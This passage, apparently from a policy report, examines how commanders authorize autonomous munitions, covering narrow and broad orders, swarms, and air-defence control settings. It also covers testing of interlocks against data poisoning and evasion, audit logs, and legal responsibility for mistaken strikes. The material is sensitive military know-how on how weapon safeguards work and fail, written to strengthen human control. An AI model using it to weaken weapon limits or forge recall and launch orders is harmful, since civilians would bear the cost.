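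The force could issue separate keys for recall orders, so that someone who stole one could stop attacks but not authorize them. The munition should treat a recall as final, and a commander who then decides to resume the attack should have to sign a new authorization.

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 bars suppliers from holding an unapproved power to disable fielded AI. It also defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", which gives a company no place in it. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law allows.

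But a supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. Suppose its engineers learn at 14:05 that the munition's software mistakes a common civilian transmitter for the radar. They should have a duty to warn the department at once, and an officer on call should have the power to suspend that software version. This keeps the decision within the chain of command but causes some delay.

The memorandum applies the same prohibition to adversaries. An enemy who could forge recall orders could disable the munition, so the interlock must check a recall order's signature as carefully as a launch order's. Read literally, the prohibition might also count against Oktenli's proposal, since a weapon that loses permissions under jamming lets an enemy prevent some uses of it. However, the same paragraph of the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, and the Department of Defense separately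 requires the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A weapon that kept every permission whatever happened to its sensors would be hard to reconcile with either requirement.

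## One authorization for many launches

The brigade commander's order covers one munition, one attack and forty minutes. A brigade that launched thirty munitions a day would need thirty such orders, and its staff would soon ask for a single order that covered more. The interlock would accept a broader order, because it checks each attack against the limits in the record, however wide they are. But wider limits would make the commander's approval of any particular attack less specific.

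### How broad an order can grow

Here are four orders the commander might sign. In the third, the brigade's sector measures 30 km by 40 km.

| Order | What the commander has judged | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the radar that a drone found in the quarry | That this object is a lawful target, and what harm an attack there would probably do | Whether anything changes before impact |
| Attack one radar model in the box, 14:00 to 14:40 | That the class is lawful to attack, and that an attack would be acceptable wherever in the box a radar turns up | Which radar, and what is next to it |
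| Attack any air-defence equipment in the sector, for 24 hours | That the class is lawful to attack, and roughly where civilians live | Conditions at any given place and hour, and how many attacks the mission is worth |
| Attack any threat, anywhere, until further notice | That the enemy is hostile and the weapon works | Almost everything about each attack |

The third order covers far more than the second. As a crude comparison, area multiplied by time is 100 × ⅔ ≈ 67 square-kilometre-hours for the box and 1,200 × 24 = 28,800 for the sector, or 432 times as much. A staff officer can check every farmhouse in the box shortly before launch, but nobody can do that for the sector, where people will also go to work, come home and go to bed while the order is valid.

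If a commander could have signed the same order a month earlier, or for a different brigade, it has probably turned back into platform approval. A commander could sign "any threat, anywhere" on any day of the war, so it adds only a name to platform approval. The interlock would still check the order's "target", "place" and "time" terms, but nearly any attack would satisfy them. The sector order reflects a real decision if the staff studied the sector that morning, but not if they copied the previous day's order and changed the date.

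Broad orders are normal at the top of a chain of command, and they do little harm there if people lower down make the narrower decisions. In February 2026, President Trump launched the American attack on Iran with the words "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." General Dan Caine read out the order at a briefing, transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The order named no targets because officers had been preparing them for months. "No aborts" presumably referred to the operation as a whole, since the law still required forces to cancel any attack that proved unlawful. At the same briefing, Hegseth said that the forces had "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". Even under such loose permissions, people still make the narrower decisions when aircraft are crewed and targets are planned, but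 there may be nobody left to make them if the weapon finds its own targets.

### Defences that fire within seconds

Some weapons need a broad order because there is no time for a narrow one. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second towards a ship whose last defence is a gun with a range of 1.5 km. The missile crosses that distance in

1,500 ÷ 300 = 5 seconds.

The captain therefore has to give permission in advance, perhaps for the gun to fire at anything in a certain sector that approaches faster than a certain speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, counts the Phalanx gun on ships and the Patriot missile system on land among such weapons.

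The captain gives this seemingly unlimited permission knowing that the gun protects a small volume of air, that few civilian objects fly fast and low towards a warship, and that the crew can switch the gun off. Because the protected volume moves with the ship, the captain has to reconsider the permission when the ship approaches an airport or joins a friendly fleet.

Larger defences add more limits. In an older public edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the US doctrine on countering aircraft and missiles, the area air defence commander draws up a plan that specifies who may decide to engage, based on the rules of engagement. Planners establish zones for particular weapons, set how many interceptors to fire at one missile, and change the procedure when stocks fall below a threshold. Where possible, they position batteries so that crews can check the result of a shot and fire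 again only if necessary. They also consider where debris will fall. According to the U.S. Air Force, the area commander can delegate regional or sector authority to trained personnel, such as an air battle manager aboard a radar aircraft. A standing permission can therefore limit place, number and delegation without requiring separate approval for each shot.

An authorization that covers many launches can also fail in ways that an order for a single launch would not. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet. The Army then kept its launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any attack. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an officer later ordered launchers to "ready" status, intending only to prepare them. The change automatically started an engagement, and the Patriot shot down a second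 friendly aircraft. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

The brigade's launcher at 13:55 had a similar weakness, because its software could have treated being ready to fire as permission to fire. The Patriot launchers needed two separate controls, one to make them ready and another to allow them to fire.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

The air-defence settings are standing permissions to fire. The strictest, "hold", allows firing only in self-defence or on a specific order; "tight" allows firing at targets positively identified as hostile; and "free", the loosest, allows firing at anything not identified as friendly. A commander might set "free" over empty sea during a missile raid and return to "tight" when friendly aircraft are due back.

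*Machines Under Command*, an essay in The American Mind, a publication of the conservative Claremont Institute, argues for extending these settings to autonomous weapons. Under its proposal, military doctrine would require the responsible commander to set a status for each weapon based on how hard it is to tell targets from everything else. The loosest settings would be available only where this is easy. The essay points out that Directive 3000.09 already lets the level of human control vary with the mission, but that the directive does not connect this to terms commanders have used for generations.

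The proposal's main strength is accountability. A control status is "a decision with a name and an owner", whereas a threshold deep in the targeting software may have neither. The essay also has a fair reply to people who do not trust commanders to choose well: the public already trusts the same commanders to set the same statuses for human crews.

A setting such as "free" permits a human crew to fire but doesn't require it. Gunners may still hold their fire if an aircraft is behaving like an airliner in trouble. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever its software and permissions allow, so the same setting becomes an instruction to attack. The essay treats the commander's choice of setting as the controlling judgment, which undervalues the crew's own judgment.

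"Free" also works worse on the ground than in the air, because airliners follow known routes and broadcast their identity, while a farmer's lorry does neither. A weapon that attacked everything it could not identify as friendly would reverse the legal presumption that, in case of doubt, a person is a civilian. "Tight" is safer, but for an autonomous weapon "positively identified" means matched to a target profile, and on a busy road most of those matches can be wrong.

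"Hold" creates a different problem for a munition that loses its link. The essay recommends "hold" for dense cities, with a person authorizing each engagement. Without a link, the munition cannot receive that authorization, and it has no crew to defend, so "hold" would prohibit it from attacking at all. That may be the right result in a city, but a commander should know before launch that a munition under "hold" is useless without a link.

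A control status also does not specify an area, a duration or a number of attacks. In air defence, the area plan sets these. Adding "tight" to the order for the radar mission could be useful, but it could not replace the box, the time window or the limit of one attack.

### Swarms

Companies and armed forces want one person to direct many drones, partly because drones now take so many people to operate. A typical first-person-view drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Just Security reports that Anduril describes its drones as "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator".

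Suppose the brigade sends twelve munitions into the box under one order. Each can dive only once, so listing their serial numbers limits the total to twelve attacks. But the staff believes there are only four radars, and the commander wants no more than four attacks in total and no more than two in any quarter of the box.

While the munitions can communicate, they can share a count. A munition claims one of the four attacks before it dives, and the others deduct it. Under jamming, several munitions may each still count the last attack as available. The safe solution is to divide the attacks before launch. Four munitions each receive permission for one attack in their own quarter of the area, and the other eight may only search and relay what they find. The limits then hold even if every link fails. The drawback is that if two radars are in the same quarter, one will survive, even though the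 commander's limits would have allowed both attacks.

The number of munitions also changes the risk that the commander accepts. If each munition has a 2% chance of hitting the wrong thing, the chance of at least one such mistake among fifty is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If all fifty munitions carry the same faulty profile, the commander may see no mistakes for weeks and then a dozen in one afternoon. The commander therefore has to judge the harm the whole launch might do. That harm may be unacceptable even when the risk from each munition looks small.

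If three munitions attack in a quarter where the order allowed two, responsibility depends on how it happened. If the staff typed the wrong number into the record, they and the commander who approved it are responsible. If the record was correct but the software passed permission from one munition to another, the people who designed, tested and approved the software have to explain why. The commander shares the responsibility if the same fault had appeared in training.

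Responsibility is harder to assign when the order is vague. According to Just Security, if a swarm pursues tanks from a formation that has scattered and breaks the law of armed conflict, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. An article in Homeland Security Newswire adds that responsibility for a weapon that keeps learning after deployment could be spread among the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. Having the commander sign the division of attacks among munitions as part of the order could reduce the confusion. The swarm's software could then lower a munition's share but never raise it.

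### A target every 86 seconds

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, claimed that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds.

This figure measures the tempo of the strikes, not their autonomy. Much of the force was crewed aircraft, including B-2 bombers and several types of fighter, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). The Pentagon's new LUCAS one-way attack drones were used in combat for the first time, but CENTCOM's list did not give the number of targets they hit. General Caine said at the Department of War briefing that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. More than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave, so a large number of strikes must have happened at nearly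 the same time.

The average is also a poor measure of how long anyone spent on a decision. If fifty teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent 50 × 86.4 seconds, or 72 minutes, on each target, even without any earlier planning.

The pace soon fell. CENTCOM had counted more than 1,250 targets struck after 48 hours (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*), which implies roughly 250 on the second day, or one every six minutes. After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 13,000 by 6 April, or about 350 a day. A large stock of prepared targets would explain the first day better than machines choosing targets by themselves. For comparison, figures from the monitoring group Airwars imply that Israel struck about 480 targets a day in the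 first weeks of its 2023 campaign in Gaza.

Software clearly helped achieve the first day's tempo, which *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, describes as "unachievable by humans alone". According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Maven targeting software helped American forces strike ten times as many targets as they could have without it. Maven's users review objects that AI has labelled, compare the available weapons and order the strike.

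Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to the account carried by NDTV. Neither statement includes how long people spent on each target or how many targets they rejected, so the public cannot tell how much judgment the final decisions involved.

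### When approval becomes routine

The US delegation to the UN talks acknowledged that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research showing that people tend to trust automated advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias, and check it less when they are short of time. In the Tornado case, the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The group argues that an operator needs to understand the system and the situation, and must be able to question the machine's recommendations.

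Software that takes over clerical work can speed up targeting without reducing scrutiny, but the time saved does not guarantee more thought about each target. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project that produced Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. CSIS also cites a series of exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If Cukor's 3% applied to the older cell, it did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Human analysis would then have fallen by two thirds even if the 20 people did nothing else, though both inputs to this estimate are rough. Defense One (2026) warned in March that faster deployment of AI could overwhelm planners' ability to validate data.

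In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the window when a mission made this necessary, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. For example, a five-second wait would use up all the time the ship's gun has.

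The group chose five seconds because it reads the research as showing that people need at least about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of its sources is a laboratory study of drivers viewing a traffic scene, which is an easier task than deciding whether a lorry is a military target and who might be near it. The group also says that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. On that view, a five-second window would often be too short, and the group calls the window a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee.

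Spending five seconds on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 minutes of one officer's day. The rule would therefore hardly have slowed the campaign in Iran, and an officer could have obeyed it while approving every target.

More importantly, it would make human approval of each attack the legal default. The brigade's munition is expected to lose its link, so it could not attack without a waiver, and somebody would have to justify using it autonomously. Much would depend on how many missions one waiver could cover. If a commander could waive the rule for a whole campaign, the waiver would become another form of platform approval.

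An officer who approves 400 requests in a row may have received 400 good ones, so a high approval rate does not prove that approval has become routine. It is more worrying if the officer sees only information that the targeting software has selected, or spends as long reviewing a request for an empty field as one for a street with a clinic. The brigade's launch orders could also become routine. If the staff presents thirty completed records every morning and the commander signs them all in two minutes, the thirty orders are no narrower in practice than one order for the whole sector.

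### Whether the software is the weapon

Platform approval assumes that officials can identify the weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that this is no longer enough. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, but people still picture a drone or a missile. The software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides which drone should strike could soon select and engage targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande would therefore extend the definition to any "agent", whether it is inside a munition or in the software that commands one.

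Bondar and Mande's main example is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now connects drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, and drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Bondar and Mande conclude that software coordinating so much of the fighting is the real weapon system. They want the American equivalent to let, for example, an Army reconnaissance drone direct a Navy loitering munition that is closer to the target.

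In that example, the Army has approved its drone and the Navy has approved its munition, but neither approval covers a program that connects the two and selects targets. The wider definition would cover that program. Maven would not necessarily count as an autonomous weapon today, since people still order its strikes, but a later version that ordered strikes itself would.

CSIS's change would extend review to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and a broad reading could include programs that only sort reports or schedule flights. Such software may change every week, too often for officials to carry out a full senior review each time. They would be tempted to approve the whole network once, with every munition that might ever connect to it, which would be a broader approval than any existing one for a platform.

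The Just Security commentary recommends smaller changes than CSIS does. It would keep the Pentagon's categories but clarify how narrow a "specific target group" must be and which category covers AI agents that plan operations. It accepts that autonomy may eventually lie mainly in a network of connected systems, so it disagrees with CSIS more about the remedy than about the problem.

Under either approach, a commander would still need to authorize each launch. The order could name the program that may assign munitions, the program's version, and the munitions it may use. Each munition's interlock would check the target, place and time, whichever program sent the request. The program should not have a key that can sign orders, because that would in effect give it release authority.

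Bondar and Mande also want a single organization to supply this software to all the services. The Pentagon may be planning something similar. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on new guidance for a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. If that command supplied the software, the software's default settings could influence launches in every brigade, including how many attacks one approval covers. A brigade commander should be free to narrow those defaults but should need a superior's approval to widen them.

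## Testing the limits and recording who authorized what

A commander who signs an order limiting a munition to one area and forty minutes relies on it to stay within both limits. Tests before fielding provide evidence that it will. If a strike goes wrong, investigators need records to establish what people ordered and what the munition did.

### Testing refusals

The interlock and the targeting software need different tests. The interlock follows fixed rules, so engineers can work out the correct answer to any request in advance. Each of its ten terms can be true, false or impossible to evaluate, so a computer can test all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Only the combination in which every term is true should lead to a release. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists this method as combinatorial testing. It also lists fuzz testing,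 in which testers feed a program random and unexpected inputs.

Trying every combination of the ten answers tests the interlock's final decision but not the calculations behind each answer. The interlock can combine the answers correctly even if it got the munition's position wrong. Testers therefore also need realistic requests that fall on either side of each limit. In these examples, the munition loses its satellite signals at launch.

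| Test | The munition should refuse | The munition should attack |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A radar 500 m inside the edge at 14:26, when the position error could be 570 m | The same radar at 14:10, when the error could be 250 m |
| Expiry | An attack that would land at 14:40:01 | An attack that would land at 14:39:59 |
| Near-match | A civilian weather radar with a similar signal | The named radar model, transmitting |
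| Software change | Any target, if technicians installed a new version after the commander signed | A valid target, with the version named in the record |
| Interference | Any target, if satellite signals return but contradict the munition's own estimate by more than the margin | A radar 2 km inside the edge, with no satellite signals |

Testers need the right-hand column because a munition that never attacked anything would pass every test on the left.

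To test resistance to deliberate interference, a separate team should try to make the munition break its limits. The manual requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and evasion (deceiving the finished system). The team should know the design in detail, since an enemy may capture a munition and take it apart. The team could also run Oktenli's tests of how a weapon regains a lost permission.

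### What the Pentagon's manual requires

The manual took effect in December 2024. Its main safeguard is a set of test data that the developers never see. Otherwise, they could tune the software to the test, knowingly or not. The set must share no items with the data they used and must include unfamiliar examples.

Test plans must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all the model's answers that are correct, precision is the share of its matches that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds. For the camera version of the brigade's munition, in the box with 400 other vehicles, accuracy is about 99%, precision about 49% and recall about 95%. Precision depends on how many other vehicles are present, so the test report should state the mix of vehicles the testers used. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not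 correspond directly to performance in operations.

The manual also requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its expected range, and whether they can recognize and react to unexpected behaviour. Nobody can react when a munition is out of contact, so prediction matters more in that case. Testers could show commanders twenty staged situations, ask in which ones the munition would attack, and compare their answers with what it does.

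The manual leaves each project to set its own required performance. It does not prescribe a separate test of limits on time and area, but test plans must satisfy Directive 3000.09 where it applies. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will keep to those limits, but neither document specifies how many successful refusals are enough.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a camera matcher usually does. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature, so it would not cover a language model that drafted attack plans for the brigade.

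### Three hundred trials without a violation

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials in which the munition could break one of its limits, and it never does. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A munition that broke its limits 1% of the time would get through the whole test without a violation only about one time in twenty. A test with no violations therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a violation rate below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit when there are no violations.

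| Trials without a violation | Rate supported at 95% confidence | Violations at that rate, with 30 launches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | Three a day |
| 300 | Below about 1% | One every three days |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% | One a month |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% | One a year |

The true rate may be far lower than the figure in the middle column, but the trials cannot show that it is. A single violation in 300 trials would raise the figure to about 1.6%. If engineers then fixed the fault, they would need new trials to support any claim about the new version of the software.

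Hardly any force would fly 3,000 munitions to test one limit, so most trials must be run on a bench or in simulation. The manual allows this but requires testers to check that the simulation faithfully represents the system and its surroundings. Simulated trials are cheap, but they all share the simulator's mistakes. If its designers forgot to model how hills block signals, even 30,000 runs without a failure won't show whether the limit holds when a hill blocks the signal.

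Real flights can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose testers fly 30 trials at each of ten sites, and the munition either keeps its limits on every flight at a site or breaks them on every flight there. The 300 trials then count as only ten independent trials, which support a claim that the violation rate is below about 26%.

### Why the figure may not hold in combat

The calculation also assumes that trials and missions are drawn at random from the same set of conditions. But testers choose trial conditions partly for safety and convenience, and in war the enemy chooses some of the conditions. An enemy who finds a situation in which the munition fails will try to recreate it. The brigade also chooses this weapon for places where jamming is heavy and crewed aircraft cannot go, so the weapon will face difficult conditions more often than it did in testing.

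For example, take a munition that finds its position by comparing the ground with stored photographs. Over fresh snow it leaves its area on one flight in ten, and otherwise it never does. If only 6 of the 300 trials took place over snow, the chance that testers saw no violation is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

The test report could correctly state that 300 trials had produced no violations, even though one in ten of a brigade's winter flights would leave the authorized area.

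Trials over snow would help more than further trials of the same kind. The manual tells testers to define the range of conditions in which the system will operate, gather evidence across the whole range and measure how closely their data match those conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. But if a report gave separate results for snow, fog, towns and heavy jamming, the brigade's staff could at least see that nobody had properly tested the munition over snow. The commander could then wait for a thaw or choose another weapon.

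### When the software changes

A software update can make all this evidence out of date. Retraining a matcher to recognize one more radar may also change how it responds to refrigerated vans. The manual warns that the same training data can produce different models on different runs, so even retraining without new data may change what the munition attacks. Shrinking a model to fit a small onboard computer can also change its behaviour, so testers have to test the version that the munition will carry, not the larger one on the developer's computer.

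Regression testing means repeating old tests to check that an update has not broken something that used to work. The manual requires plans for it and encourages automation, which makes frequent updates more practical. But the hidden test data become less useful each time they are used. If testers report that version 7 failed on vans at dusk, developers will add pictures of vans at dusk, and version 8 may pass without being any better on other unfamiliar vehicles. The manual provides for the hidden set to keep growing, which partly addresses this problem.

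The legal review depends on the same evidence, because the lawyers approved the munition based on a description of what it attacks and how reliably it does so. If an update adds lorries to its targets, or doubles its wrong matches in towns, the brigade no longer has the munition they approved. The manual does not set out a procedure for repeating the legal review, and Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review only when changes are substantial. Retraining the matcher probably is a substantial change, while correcting the battery display probably isn't. Somebody has to decide this for each update, and the supplier should not decide alone.

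The authorization record can connect a launch to this decision. It should contain a digest of the complete software, including the trained model and the library of target profiles, because two munitions might carry different files under the same version number. The office that approves updates could sign a short certificate listing the digest, the tests that version passed, the conditions they covered and the applicable legal review. The launcher would reject any version without a certificate, and the commander would see the tested conditions before signing the authorization.

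The interlock's version check can conflict with another of the manual's safeguards, which requires testers to support ways for a fielded system to return to an earlier version if it performs badly. A munition that did this in flight would no longer match the version in its record, so the interlock would block every attack. Blocking is right if the commander never considered the older version. If the commander wants the mission to continue, the order has to name both versions.

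### The GAO's survey of ten projects

The GAO's survey suggests that the Pentagon may not have enough people to carry out these safeguards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department applies its "responsible AI" tenets. The GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the answers predate Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026.

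The four officials who reported requirements that did not match the tenets may have meant that none of the requirements matched, which is how EconoTimes describes their answer. Of the ten officials, three did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment, and the other seven said it would. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. The four who had identified none may not have looked as hard, so they are not necessarily in a better position.

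Ten projects out of at least 378 are too few to show how common these problems are, and the GAO does not claim otherwise. The tenets are also only guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the 2021 document behind them was a memo, not a department instruction. A weapon project could ignore the tenets but would still have to follow the test manual.

Two of the complaints affect testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The manual requires project managers to give testers access to training data and technical specifications, which they can hardly do if the supplier withholds them. The Marine Corps said that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much weapons work takes place.

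The department's Responsible AI Division belongs to the office that issues the department's guidance on testing AI and manages the toolkit that the manual tells testers to use, though the division does not test weapons itself. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the division's seven vacant posts during a reorganization. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished as of April. A council through which the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

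The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing problem and give the council a charter, but by 22 October it had done neither. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of software that sorts maintenance reports, but if nobody is available to test a munition that searches for its own targets, the problem with snow may go undiscovered until winter.

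### Reconstructing a strike

Suppose the brigade's munition finds a radar beside the farmhouse at 14:26 and destroys it at 14:27:40. The explosion kills a family of four who had driven home at 14:05. The strike met all ten terms of the order. Investigators would need the following records.

| Record | What it should contain in this case |
|---|---|
| The order | The signed authorization, the delegations above it and the screen that the commander saw when signing |
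| Information relied on | The drone's images of the farmhouse from 13:30, the map of the box and the report on the neighbouring unit |
| The weapon | Serial number, software digest, target profile, and the tests and legal review that covered them |
| Launch check | Each term, its result and the time |
| Attack check | Each term and the numbers behind it, such as the radar's estimated position, the possible error and the strength of the match |
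| Refusals | Every earlier request that the interlock blocked, and the reason |
| Messages | Any recall order, when the staff sent it and whether the munition acknowledged it |

The log should record the measured values as well as the result of each check, because "place: true" could mean that the radar was two kilometres inside the boundary or only a few metres. It should also record refused requests. If a munition sent requests to attack six tractors before it found the radar, a log of only the successful match would hide that problem.

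The launcher can store everything up to 14:00. Later records are harder to preserve, because a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks and may have no link. It could send a short summary whenever a link briefly returns, or carry a small recorder strong enough to survive, though this would add some weight. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators read the target list from unencrypted computers in the drones' wreckage. An enemy could do the same, so the munition should encrypt each entry with a public key whose matching private key stays at headquarters.

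People may also have reasons to change the records afterwards. If each entry includes a digest of the one before it, altering an earlier entry creates a mismatch, although someone who controls the whole file could recalculate the digests. The launcher can make this harder by sending the latest digest to the division before launch and again after the mission. The records will still be incomplete if the interlock failed to log something. A unit outside the brigade should keep the master copy, because otherwise the brigade would be investigating itself.

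### What the record leaves open

Investigators can establish from these records that someone used the brigade commander's key to sign the order, that the division had delegated the necessary authority, and that the latest observation of the farmhouse was 57 minutes old at impact. The signature alone does not prove that the commander used the key, particularly if the headquarters kept it on a shared computer.

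Investigators also cannot tell from the records alone whether the decision was reasonable. Legally, that depends on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time, not on what emerged later. Investigators would have to ask whether another drone was free to look at the farmhouse at 13:55, whether the staff knew that families in the area came home after lunch, and how much the next day's flight depended on destroying a radar that afternoon. The records make these questions easier to answer, because nobody can later claim that a drone checked the house at 14:00. But the answers still require judgment, and competent officers may disagree about them.

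Good records can also make a poor decision look careful. Staff who know that investigators may read their reasons will tend to write ones that sound right, and may copy them from one order to the next. The time a commander spent on the approval screen is a useful but ambiguous clue. Four seconds might mean that the commander did not read the order, or had spent all morning planning it.

### Who is responsible

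The strike may have been lawful even though it killed a family, if the commander reasonably believed the farmhouse was empty and the expected harm was not excessive. But if a second drone was available and nobody thought to send it, the commander and staff may have failed to take feasible precautions. A person who wrote the order badly cannot defend themselves by showing that the strike stayed within it.

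Suppose the camera version of the munition stays within its area and time window but mistakes a dairy van for a radar and kills the driver. Responsibility then depends on who knew, or should have known, that it could make this mistake. If the test report warned about vans and the staff ignored it, the staff and the commander are responsible. If the supplier concealed the problem, or officials approved the software without proper tests, most of the responsibility shifts to the supplier or those officials. Even then, a commander who used the munition outside its tested conditions bears much of the responsibility.

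Perhaps nobody did anything seriously wrong. Each person may have decided reasonably, and the van may have looked like a radar in a way that no test revealed. Critics of autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap. Criminal law does not easily fill it, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

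Launch authorization narrows the gap by ensuring that a named person accepted the target, area and time, and has to explain why. This is useful even when the explanation turns out to be good. But it would be unfair to blame that person for every hidden fault in the software. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that human control requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, gained through testing and training. A force that has not given its commanders that understanding shares responsibility for the launches they authorize.

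Under Additional Protocol I, the state is itself responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. If the strike was lawful, the state may owe the driver's family nothing under this rule, but it can still investigate, acknowledge the death and offer payment.

A second strike of the same kind would be harder to excuse. Once investigators have found that version 7.2 misidentifies dairy vans as radars, the department should suspend that version or forbid its use where such vans are common. If another brigade launches it on a similar road a week later, that brigade's commander can plead ignorance only if nobody passed on the warning. The mishap database that Deveraux proposes would help if each report identified the exact software and the conditions in which it failed.
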